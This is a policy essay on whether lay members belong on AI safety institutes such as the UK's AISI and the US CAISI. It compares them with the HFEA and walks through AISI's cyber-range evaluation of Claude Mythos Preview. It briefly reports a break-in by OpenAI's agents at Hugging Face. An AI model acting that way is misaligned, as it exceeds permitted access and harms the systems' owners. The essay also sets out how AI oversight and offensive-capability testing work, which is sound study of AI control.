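# Should lay members sit on AI safety institutes, or only on AI licensing and standards bodies?

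## What a lay seat is and why AI safety institutes raise a difficulty

A lay member is someone appointed to an official body because they are not an expert or practitioner in its field. Lay members sit on many of the bodies that license medical technology or review research ethics. They usually serve alongside experts and read the same papers, and they often have an equal vote.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The UK announced the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its US counterpart, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2025 and 2026, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The institutes work mainly on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Most institutes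 are technical units inside government that grant no licences and often have no governing board.

It is therefore unclear what a lay member of an AI safety institute would do. Lay members of a medical licensing committee take part in its decisions, but those at a testing laboratory might have nothing to decide. Lay members might belong instead on the bodies that license AI systems or write standards for them.

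### Who counts as lay

UK fertility law has an unusually exact definition of a lay member. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Under the HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), a lay member is someone who has never been a registered doctor, been concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or taken part in commissioning or funding research that does so. The definition consists only of exclusions, so a lay member can be well informed and need not be typical of the public.

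The HFEA's *Secretary of State appoints new members* lists an expert in AI and data transparency and Graham James, a former Bishop of Norwich, among the seven people who joined the Authority in 2022. An AI expert who has never worked in fertility is a lay person at the HFEA but would not be one on a body that licensed frontier models. Whether someone is lay therefore depends on the field, and whoever drafts the rules has to decide where the field ends. Under the *Council for the Regulation of Health Care Professionals (Appointment etc.) Regulations 2002*, one test of a lay person was never having belonged to any of a long list of professions, including pharmacy, dentistry, osteopathy and nursing. The HFEA's list of people who don't count as lay names only one profession, doctors. Someone drafting rules for AI would have less to go on in deciding, for example, whether a software engineer who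 has never trained a model is lay.

Experts hold their seats because of what they know. A stakeholder member speaks for an organised interest such as a union, consumer group, charity or company, while a lay member speaks for no organisation. The HFEA keeps stakeholder and lay roles separate. Patient organisations and professional bodies each have their own stakeholder group, and both groups met in April and May 2026, according to the minutes in the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) papers. The groups give their views, but only the Authority's members vote.

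A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lottery to reflect the population. They hear evidence, deliberate, make recommendations and then disband. A lay member is chosen individually and serves for years. One person cannot mirror the population, which a well-drawn mini-public roughly can, but a lay member comes to each new file having read many earlier ones.

### Three reasons for giving the public a part

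In 1990 the American policy scholar Daniel Fiorino set out three arguments for public participation in decisions about environmental risk, and later writers have kept his labels. The normative argument is that rule by experts alone does not fit democratic ideals, so people who live with a risk have a right to a say in decisions about it, whether or not the decisions improve. The substantive argument is that lay judgements about risk can be as sound as those of experts, or sounder, so including them improves decisions. The instrumental argument is that effective participation makes decisions more legitimate, more readily accepted and more effective in practice. A US National Academies volume on risk applied the same three arguments to deliberation among people with different interests.

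The three arguments do not support a lay *seat* equally well. The right to a say belongs to everyone the risk affects, so elections or mini-publics honour it better than a minister's appointee does. The substantive argument depends on the question before the committee. A lay person has little to add on how often a mutation causes disease, but may have a good deal to add on how bad a disease has to be to justify a certain kind of intervention. The instrumental argument works only if the public knows that the lay member exists and believes that the member could have changed the outcome.

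Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who organise participation in environmental governance and found that their reasons for doing so were mainly instrumental, along with a legalistic one, that the law required it. The interviews concern motives, so they cannot show whether participation worked. But they suggest a risk that an AI safety institute could add a lay seat to reassure people without first asking what the member is for.

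### Findings, permissions and specifications

Suppose a developer has built a frontier model that may be able to break into computer networks. Three kinds of body could deal with it.

An evaluator measures what an AI system can do and reports the result, for example that a model completed 30 of 100 simulated break-ins, but it has no power to permit or forbid the system. A licensing body grants or refuses the permission that the law requires before an activity can go ahead. It would decide whether the developer may release the model, and on what conditions. A standards body writes the technical specifications that others use to judge products or firms. These might set out how developers must run break-in tests and which safeguards they must keep in place.

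These are functions, and one organisation can have several. The HFEA issues licences, and its full membership also considers changes to the Code of Practice that clinics follow. But the function determines what members can sensibly vote on. They can vote on whether to grant a permission or how to word a specification, but not on whether the model completed 30 simulated break-ins. A lay member who doubted that figure would need technical grounds, and would then be acting as an expert.

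The UK government set up its institute as an evaluator from the start. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute would be "not a regulator", that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system "safe", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. The document predates the institute's renaming, but it is still the clearest official account of what an evaluator is.

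An evaluator still has to settle questions of value before and after measuring. Before testing, someone chooses what to test. The 2023 paper named four early priorities: capabilities that help people do harm, such as weapons acquisition; effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of human control. Measurement can't determine how much effort each deserves. After testing, someone decides how alarming a result is. That involves a risk threshold, the level of capability or expected harm above which a system must face restrictions or more safeguards. Fiorino observed in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* that expert knowledge had not taken the politics out of technically based policy, although many people had expected it to. That seems true of AI testing too, though it doesn't settle whether a lay seat is the remedy.

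### A lay seat that plainly fits

The HFEA's founding statute, the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, guarantees a lay majority. The Secretary of State appoints every member. Neither the chair nor the deputy chair may be a professional, and professionals must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. At the meeting of 20 May 2026 there were eight lay members and four professionals.

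They do not decide everything. A panel of three HFEA employees handles routine matters, such as most licence renewals, and by default takes licensing matters when officers are unsure where they belong. Complex or controversial licensing goes to the Licence Committee, on which Authority members sit. Another group of members, the Statutory Approvals Committee, must approve each new inherited condition before clinics may test embryos for it.

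For example, the HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2025) minutes record that on 27 May 2025 five members considered an application from a clinic in Exeter to test embryos for a rare inherited disorder of testosterone production. Chromosomal males with the disorder may be born with genitals that look female or ambiguous, and their bodies then masculinise at puberty. Frances Flinter, an emeritus professor of clinical genetics, chaired the meeting, and the other members included Graham James, the former bishop.

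Their file contained the clinic's application, an anonymised expert review, a statement from the patient charity Genetic Alliance UK and the minutes of a 2010 decision on a related condition. A specialist adviser confirmed that the papers described the condition correctly, and a legal adviser attended. So an expert, a stakeholder organisation and a lay member each contributed to the decision in a different way.

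Some of the questions were factual. If both parents carry the mutation, an embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting it from both. The clinic was concerned about male embryos, which are half the total, so the chance of an affected child in each pregnancy is one in eight. The reviewer put the likelihood that a male with both copies shows the condition at close to 100%. The legal question was different, because members had to be satisfied that there was a significant risk of a *serious* disability, illness or medical condition. The form that guides them, in the HFEA's *SAC decision trees* (2025), has them explain why they think the condition is serious.

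The committee judged the condition by its worst symptoms: repeated and painful surgery, lifelong hormone treatment, a raised risk of testicular cancer, impaired fertility and the psychological burden on the child and family. It authorised the test, and also the selection of embryos by sex to avoid the condition. Two people who accept every clinical fact could still disagree about whether the condition justifies selecting embryos. Whether a condition counts as serious can also change over time. Flinter told the Authority in May 2026 that more than 2,000 approved conditions were being reviewed, because advances in treatment may have taken some of them below the legal threshold.

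Several features make James's seat a real one:

- There is a decision to vote on. The committee approves, refuses or adjourns, and no member present may abstain. That rule matters for lay members, since silence is the easiest form of deference, the tendency to accept the experts' view instead of forming or pressing one's own.
- The decision contains a question of value that clinical knowledge cannot settle alone. Here it is the word "serious".
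- Members must give reasons, and the HFEA publishes them. The Licence Committee's rules go further: if it rejects an adviser's advice, it must record why and send that record to the parties. A lay member who doubts an expert thus has a procedure to use.
- The seat has legal tenure. Members serve terms of about three years under an Act of Parliament, so the HFEA's managers cannot drop a lay member who becomes awkward. One appointment notice, the HFEA's *New members appointed to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*, put the pay at £7,883 a year for three days a month.

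One gap in the model is that the guarantee of a lay majority covers the Authority as a whole, while the standing orders set no lay number for the Statutory Approvals Committee. Another is that the minutes do not usually attribute comments or votes to individuals, so outsiders cannot tell whether James changed anything on 27 May. The Exeter case establishes only that the seat gave him the means to do so. Evidence on whether lay members do change outcomes has to come from the studies of expert committees.

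### What follows for AI safety institutes

An institute that only evaluates lacks the first feature, a decision to vote on, and may also lack the legal tenure. There are three ways to respond.

One option is to keep lay seats for licensing and standards bodies. On this view, a lay seat is useful because these bodies issue permissions or specifications. A lay member of an institute would only hear test results, and their presence would make it look as if the public had consented to them. This rule is clear, but in a country that has an institute and no licensing body for AI, lay members would have nowhere to sit. It also leaves the institute's staff to choose what to test.

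Another option is to put lay members on institutes as well. Lay people can be useful even to a body that grants no licences. According to the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, ministers who regulate medicines take advice from committees on which lay representatives sit beside senior specialists. These committees only advise. An institute could have a similar committee to advise on test priorities or publication. The obvious obstacle is secrecy. The government argued for a state institute in 2023 partly because some tests touch on national security and need very sensitive knowledge. A lay member who could not see those results could advise only on the rest of the institute's work.

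The last option is to give institutes lay input in some form other than a seat. Fiorino's 1990 survey covered five such forms: public hearings, ballot initiatives, public surveys, negotiated rule making (in which officials and affected parties draft a rule together) and citizens review panels. Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, points to a case from 2023, when the UK's data protection regulator considered evidence from a citizens' council on biometrics when writing its guidance. As the EU's AI Act was passing into law, she also noted that it had no definitive provision for direct public involvement, only a planned advisory forum of stakeholders. The British AI safety institute's founding paper included some ideas for public input, such as platforms for collecting it on risk assessment and a process for the public to report harms. But it proposed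 to consult "expert communities" on the design of the evaluations themselves. Lay input without a seat is easier to arrange, but it is also easier to ignore, because the institute's staff make every decision and need not explain why they set the advice aside.

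## How AI safety institutes are set up and whether there is a board to join

Unlike the HFEA, most AI safety institutes have no basis in legislation. Governments set them up quickly, usually inside a ministry or an existing research body. Anyone adding a lay seat would have to start from that structure, so it matters who runs each institute, who can overrule its head, and whether it already has a board.

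### The UK institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate, which is an internal division of a government department. Its website still used that word in October 2026. A directorate has no legal personality, so AISI cannot sign a contract in its own name and its staff work for the department. When the UK and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to share research and exchange staff, two ministers signed the memorandum, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

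Ministers can also move a directorate by announcement, as happened two months later. AISI had belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham dissolved within days of becoming prime minister on 20 July 2026, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, places AISI under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) more exactly places it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new unit that also houses Downing Street. No Act had created AISI, so the government had none to amend. At the end of November, AISI's website still placed it in the abolished department.

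In January 2025, ministers told a Commons committee that they would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). They had not done so by November 2026, when another Commons committee reported that AISI's work still depended on voluntary cooperation. That committee also wanted a separate regulator, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

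AISI's directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Their predecessor, Adam Beaumont, was still interim director in June 2026. Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over from the founding director, Oliver Ilott, in September 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

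AISI has a chair and a vice-chair who rank above its directors but may not have authority over them. The chair is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Jade Leung became vice-chair when she stepped back at the end of September 2026 from her full-time jobs as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) describes her new role as giving strategic advice on AI safety and security, and mentions no vote or power to overrule the directors. She is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford. AISI has listed no governing board for Hogarth to chair.

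The AI Security Institute has had an advisory board since 2023, when it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. The board's first members included the head of GCHQ, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who had chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners. In June 2026 the institute described the board's members as leaders in national security and machine learning, but it named only Bengio and did not set out the board's duties.

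Stokes-Lampard would have counted as lay under a definition like the HFEA's, but she was also a national figure in medicine, and ministers presumably chose her for that. Her seat is a better precedent for appointing someone from outside the field to an AI institute than for appointing an ordinary member of the public.

Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, written in 2025 while he was technology secretary, Peter Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed about its work. The practice has continued under Burnham. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked him in the Commons in September 2026 about a report that the developer Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee asked the government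 about a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

The directors' letter of November 2026 took the same route. In it they warned the prime minister that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, and the government published it on 30 November, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. That day Burnham reported AISI's view to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, and announced a new government committee on AI. The warning reached Parliament quickly, but it went through a politician who could have kept it to himself.

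### The US centre

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Department of Commerce. In the autumn of 2026 the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the name on 12 October, and the Associated Press (2026) used it on 30 November. The change fits an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", which The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported. Legislators' proposals for the centre still use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

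CAISI has much less money than AISI. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for 2026, while AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives AISI almost six times CAISI's funding, because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan to CAISI's budget. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

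The head of CAISI has had no job security. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he became director. Officials had realised that he used to be a researcher at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director on 8 November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

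Political control extended to the centre's work as well as its leadership. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In October CNA, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff were already informally reporting to the White House. Some critics it interviewed feared that the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

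Outside organisations can join NIST's AI consortium, which was set up in 2024 as the AI Safety Consortium and grew to about 280 members. Its six task groups now cover subjects such as evaluation, bias, and chemical and biological security. But according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST has shared no records of the consortium's meetings, and applicants must be organisations with relevant technical capabilities. A patients' charity or a trade union would struggle to qualify, and an individual couldn't apply.

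Two proposals in Congress would put CAISI into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act cleared the House Science Committee unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient but withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million. The bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Neither Roll Call's nor Transformer's account of the bill mentions a board.

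The other proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, is a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office, the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, and the centre would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees. CAISI would also license the private auditors that large frontier developers would have to hire, and could revoke an auditor's licence for a material failure of independence.

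That power matters for lay membership because someone with no knowledge of machine learning could vote sensibly on whether an auditor has grown too close to its client. But the summary mentions no governing board or advisory committee for CAISI. The only advisory committee it mentions would help with a review of liquid cooling in data centres, with members from industry, national laboratories and universities.

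### Institutes in other countries

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having institutes similar to AISI. South Korea has one too, and the EU's AI Office does overlapping work as part of a regulator. The table shows the form that eight of these bodies took when governments created them. The last column is inferred from that form, except for the EU, where outsiders already have seats.

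| Body | Legal form | Power over AI developers | Where a lay seat could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models; the Commission can fine providers | The existing advisory forum of companies, academics and civil society groups |
| Japan | Unit inside a government IT agency | None | A panel advising the agency |
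| Singapore | Research centre at Nanyang Technological University | None | A panel advising the university centre or its government funders |
| Canada | Unit of the federal industry department, with research run through two outside bodies | None | A panel advising the department |
| South Korea | Unit of a state-funded electronics research institute | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the country's AI law | The host institute's governing body, or a panel advising the unit |
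| India | Network of partner institutions under the government's AI programme | None | A committee of the programme |
| France | Partnership of existing public bodies, with no legal entity of its own | None as a partnership | The steering arrangements, which government officials run |
| Australia | Unit of the federal industry department | None; monitors, tests and shares information | A panel advising the department |

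These arrangements can change as quickly as the British one did, but outside the EU every institute is a small part of a larger body that holds the legal powers and the money. Lay members of the Japanese agency's governing body, for example, would spend most of their time on matters other than AI safety.

The EU comes closest to having public seats. Under the AI Act, three groups assist the Commission and the member states: an AI Board of national government representatives, a scientific panel of independent experts, and an advisory forum with members from industry, small firms, universities and civil society. The Act reserves none of the forum's seats for lay people.

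An AI safety institute can have a legal basis without having a board. South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, gives the science minister the power to run a safety institute, but that power does not in itself give outsiders a vote on what the institute does.

### What a seat could mean

People who call for lay members on an AI safety institute could have at least three kinds of seat in mind. One way to compare them is a test of accountability that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The test has three conditions: others can see what an organisation does, a competent forum can make it justify its conduct, and that forum can impose consequences. The paper also rates six ways of governing AI, including AISI. The ratings are Rost's judgements alone, and he offers the patterns in them only as hypotheses,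 but the test does not depend on them.

A seat on a *statutory board* can meet all three conditions. Parliament would create a body separate from any department and give its members defined powers, which might include appointing the chief executive, approving the yearly plan and budget, and setting the rules on publication. The chief executive would have to follow the board's lawful decisions, and a lay member's vote would count the same as an expert's.

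An evaluator needs one exception to that, since test results should not be put to a vote. British law deals with this problem at the National Audit Office, which examines public spending. A 2011 Act gave the Office a board with a majority of non-executive members, who come from outside the organisation. The board shares responsibility for strategy and oversees resources, but the head of the Office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, keeps complete discretion over the audits, including whether to carry out a particular value-for-money study.

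A law for AISI could protect the findings in the same way and still let the board set testing priorities. That would go further than the audit model. The argument against it is that ministers or companies might lobby board members to keep an awkward subject off the list. The argument for it is that choosing what to test is a value judgment.

On an *advisory board*, a member sees at least some of the work and can ask questions, but cannot impose consequences. AISI's board appears to be of this kind, judging by its published description. An adviser has some influence if the directors must consult them before settling the yearly plan and they may publish a dissent, but almost none if they only attend two briefings a year under a confidentiality agreement. In the US, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires formal advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints among their members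 and to hold meetings open to the public unless an exemption applies, for instance for classified material.

The third kind is a seat on a *departmental board*. British departments have boards of ministers, senior officials and non-executives, which advise on and supervise the running of the whole department, while ministers decide policy. The Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for AISI, also handles many other things, from civil service recruitment to government cars, so a lay non-executive there might ask about AISI once or twice a year. Departments also tend to choose non-executives for their experience of running large organisations, rather than because they are lay.

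Seats already exist on AISI's advisory board, the EU's forum and NIST's consortium, but these groups admit people for their expertise or for the organisation they represent. Ministers could change that at AISI without legislation by inviting two or three lay people to join the advisory board, though a later minister could drop them just as easily.

A lay member would have nothing binding to vote on. AISI has no published body whose votes bind its directors, and neither of the American proposals, as described by their sponsors and the press, would create one for CAISI. An expert adviser such as Bengio has no binding vote either, but he is well known enough that newspapers would report it if he resigned in protest. A lay adviser's resignation might go unnoticed, so lay members need formal rights more than experts do.

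### What a statutory board would give and what it would cost

A statute could protect members' tenure, but only if its drafters include that protection. AISI's advisers have no published protection like the HFEA members' fixed terms, and Burns's removal shows what can happen without it. Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, a Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, and the summary includes no fixed term or limit on dismissal. Burns could have lost his job just as fast under that law. Presidents also claim a constitutional power to dismiss executive officials, so an American board might have weaker protection than a British one even if Congress tried to provide it.

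The other gain is more independence in the institute's work. Transformer argues that establishing CAISI in law would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. That seems right, but it is less clear that the law would protect publication, because an administration could still order the centre to keep its reports to itself. A duty to publish, with a board to enforce it, would make such an order harder to give. The British case for independence is different because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, speaks for AISI and also leads the government's AI Taskforce, which aims to spread the use of AI and drive growth. A minister in that position has a reason to play down an alarming result, though there is no sign that Narayan has done so.

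Neither AISI nor CAISI has a statute. AISI has kept its funding and its freedom to publish under three prime ministers, while CAISI lost a director and then its publications within three months. Legal form cannot explain this difference, which probably comes from the attitude of the people in charge. AISI has not yet faced a hostile government, so its present strength isn't good evidence that it can do without legal protection.

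A board would not solve two of the institutes' main problems, one of which is access to models. Developers let AISI test their models by voluntary agreement, and in September 2026 the institute disclosed that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A British board could have complained but could not have ordered Anthropic to provide access.

The other is influence. When the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the decision. Officials and presidential advisers made the decision among themselves. A statutory board would have been more clearly responsible for CAISI's findings, but nobody outside the centre would have had to act on them.

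The first worry about a board is that it would slow the institute down. AISI says it was designed to work like a start-up inside government. It published its findings on an earlier version of Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, according to The Indian Express. A board that met monthly could not have cleared them in time. This worry applies less to a board that approves a yearly plan and leaves publication to the director. Legislation would also take up staff and parliamentary time, and the promise of January 2025 shows how long even a government in favour can take.

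A lay seat would also raise security problems, because AISI works with the intelligence agencies and board members would need clearance to see all of its work. Vetting takes time and may put off the people a lay seat is meant to attract. A cleared member would also learn things they could not discuss in public, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the seat is working.

Losing close ties to ministers may matter most. Transformer attributes part of AISI's influence to its staff's links with the centre of government, and Leung was for a time both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser. In October 2026 Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new ones from British testers. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister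 says*, he attributed his confidence in future access to conversations with the US government. An arm's-length body could still write to the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did, but it would find it harder to get a minister to negotiate with Washington for it, because ministers have less reason to use their influence for a body they do not control.

These drawbacks apply mostly to a board that runs the institute day to day. They are much smaller for a board that only helps choose the director, approves the yearly plan, makes sure the institute publishes what it can, and reports to Parliament once a year. Ministers could create such a board by statute and still keep AISI in the Cabinet Office, rather than making it a separate body. The head of AISI would then answer to both ministers and the board, so there would have to be a written rule for which prevails when a minister wants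 a test dropped and the board wants it run.

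## How a model evaluation runs and where a lay member could take part

Lay members who helped a board approve a yearly plan would still not be directly involved in AISI's main work, which is evaluating individual models. The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how AISI does this. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it generally because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI's findings came out on 13 April. The Indian Express reported that AISI was the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing.

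### Getting access

Every evaluation starts with a voluntary agreement. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), in which both sides agreed to continue researching AI capabilities and security risks through Anthropic's partnership with AISI. The memorandum is not legally binding, though it allows for separate agreements that are. The US institute has a similar arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

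Most of the British memorandum concerns other matters, such as AI tools to help citizens use government services online and support for start-ups. The government was therefore exploring uses for Anthropic's products while its own institute tested them for danger. Whether this is acceptable and what AISI should promise in return for access are questions of value, and there is nothing to measure at this stage. Ministers and the company decide the terms, which a lay adviser could ask to see but could not change.

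AISI's researchers do not learn how developers trained a model, so they have to judge it mainly by what it does.

### Choosing and running the tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had most of its tests ready before Mythos Preview arrived. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how AISI has measured AI hacking ability since 2023, starting with questions in a chat window and moving on to harder exercises. These include capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag", and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model attacks in many linked steps.

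The main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

Ministers had already settled which kinds of risk AISI studies. In a February 2025 speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described the institute's staff as scientists and said that they were "not politicians – nor should they be". His description fits running a test better than designing one. The Last Ones has no active defenders, so it resembles a small firm with poor security more than a bank. When AISI's staff built it, they also decided whose network to worry about first.

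AISI made a similar decision about the attacker when it capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. AISI may have set the cap to limit cost, but the cap also implies an assumption about how much an attacker would spend.

AISI's technical staff now make these choices, which are partly value judgments. A lay member could reasonably ask why the two ranges represent a company and an industrial site rather than a hospital or a local council. Engineers would have to say whether a simulated hospital could be realistic. This conversation could happen months before a new model arrives, so it is one of the easier stages at which to include someone from outside.

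The testing stage is measurement. AISI directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

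With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Statisticians and whoever pays for the computing should decide how many more attempts are worth running. A lay observer could check that AISI had reported all ten attempts, but an engineer from outside the institute would do that better.

### Deciding what the results mean

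AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The test ranges had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts.

Others read the same figures differently. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* put the successful takeover in its headline and the limitations further down. The journalist Tom Quinn began with what AISI had been unable to establish, and wrote that it was still unclear whether Anthropic's claims were true. The argument continued after Anthropic released a successor in June. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos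 Preview on a range of cyber tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

Further tests can settle part of this disagreement. AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would show whether the model also succeeds against better defences. But AISI had to decide how to word its findings before it had those results. Too strong a warning might lead small firms to waste money and ignore the next one, while too weak a warning leaves them exposed. AISI's staff currently make the value judgement about which mistake is worse.

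AISI also went beyond the figures in this case, advising organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs. It called investment in cyber defence vital.

A lay member could contribute here without testing the model. They could read the draft and say what a small business owner would take from it, and whether that reader would find the caveats. AISI could learn some of this by trying the draft on a few members of the public, but a lay member would also have the standing to object that the summary overstates or understates a risk, and to keep objecting in later evaluations. The scientists would remain responsible for the percentages.

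### Telling the developer and advising ministers

When testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) find a problem with a model, they share it with the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI made this possible by giving the testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. AISI's account of the Mythos evaluation does not cover the institute's exchanges with Anthropic.

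Evaluators can confirm by measurement that a flaw exists, but how long a company should have to fix it before anyone else is told is a value judgement, because other people may be at risk in the meantime. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the supplier 90 days. With AI models, AISI and the developer appear to settle the timing between themselves. Lay members could help write a general rule on timing without seeing any particular flaw, though they would be poorly placed to decide an urgent exception.

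AISI's findings also reach ministers. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was intended to provide evidence, not policy recommendations. But evidence and advice were already closely linked, as Leung reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary while she held her two posts.

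In their November 2026 letter to Burnham, the directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and called themselves "highly uncertain" about how events would unfold, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. These are expert judgements that go beyond test results, and the minister who receives them cannot easily check them.

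For this step, the Commons business committee has proposed that ministers decide what risks society should accept and that AISI supply the technical evidence, according to the Society for Computers and Law. On that view, the value judgement already belongs to ministers, who are mostly lay people and whom voters can remove. The case for a lay member is that ministers do not see some information, such as the findings that staff left out of a four-page letter. A lay reader could ask about those omissions before the advice went to the minister.

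### Clearance, confidentiality and speed

The usual reply to the security clearance problem is that the government can clear lay people as it clears officials. Some non-specialists already have access to secrets. Many members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee have never worked in intelligence but read highly classified material, and jurors in some terrorism trials hear evidence in closed court.

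Vetting lay members could work for two or three standing members, but it would work less well for a larger or changing group because each new member would have to wait for clearance. Vetting also usually requires several years' residence in the UK, which would exclude some recent migrants, and British clearance might not be enough for material that American agencies have shared. But much of the useful work needs little or no secret material. A member could discuss in outline which computer networks to simulate, or read a draft that AISI was about to publish. It would be harder to involve lay members in chemical and biological tests, since even the choice of tasks might reveal something dangerous.

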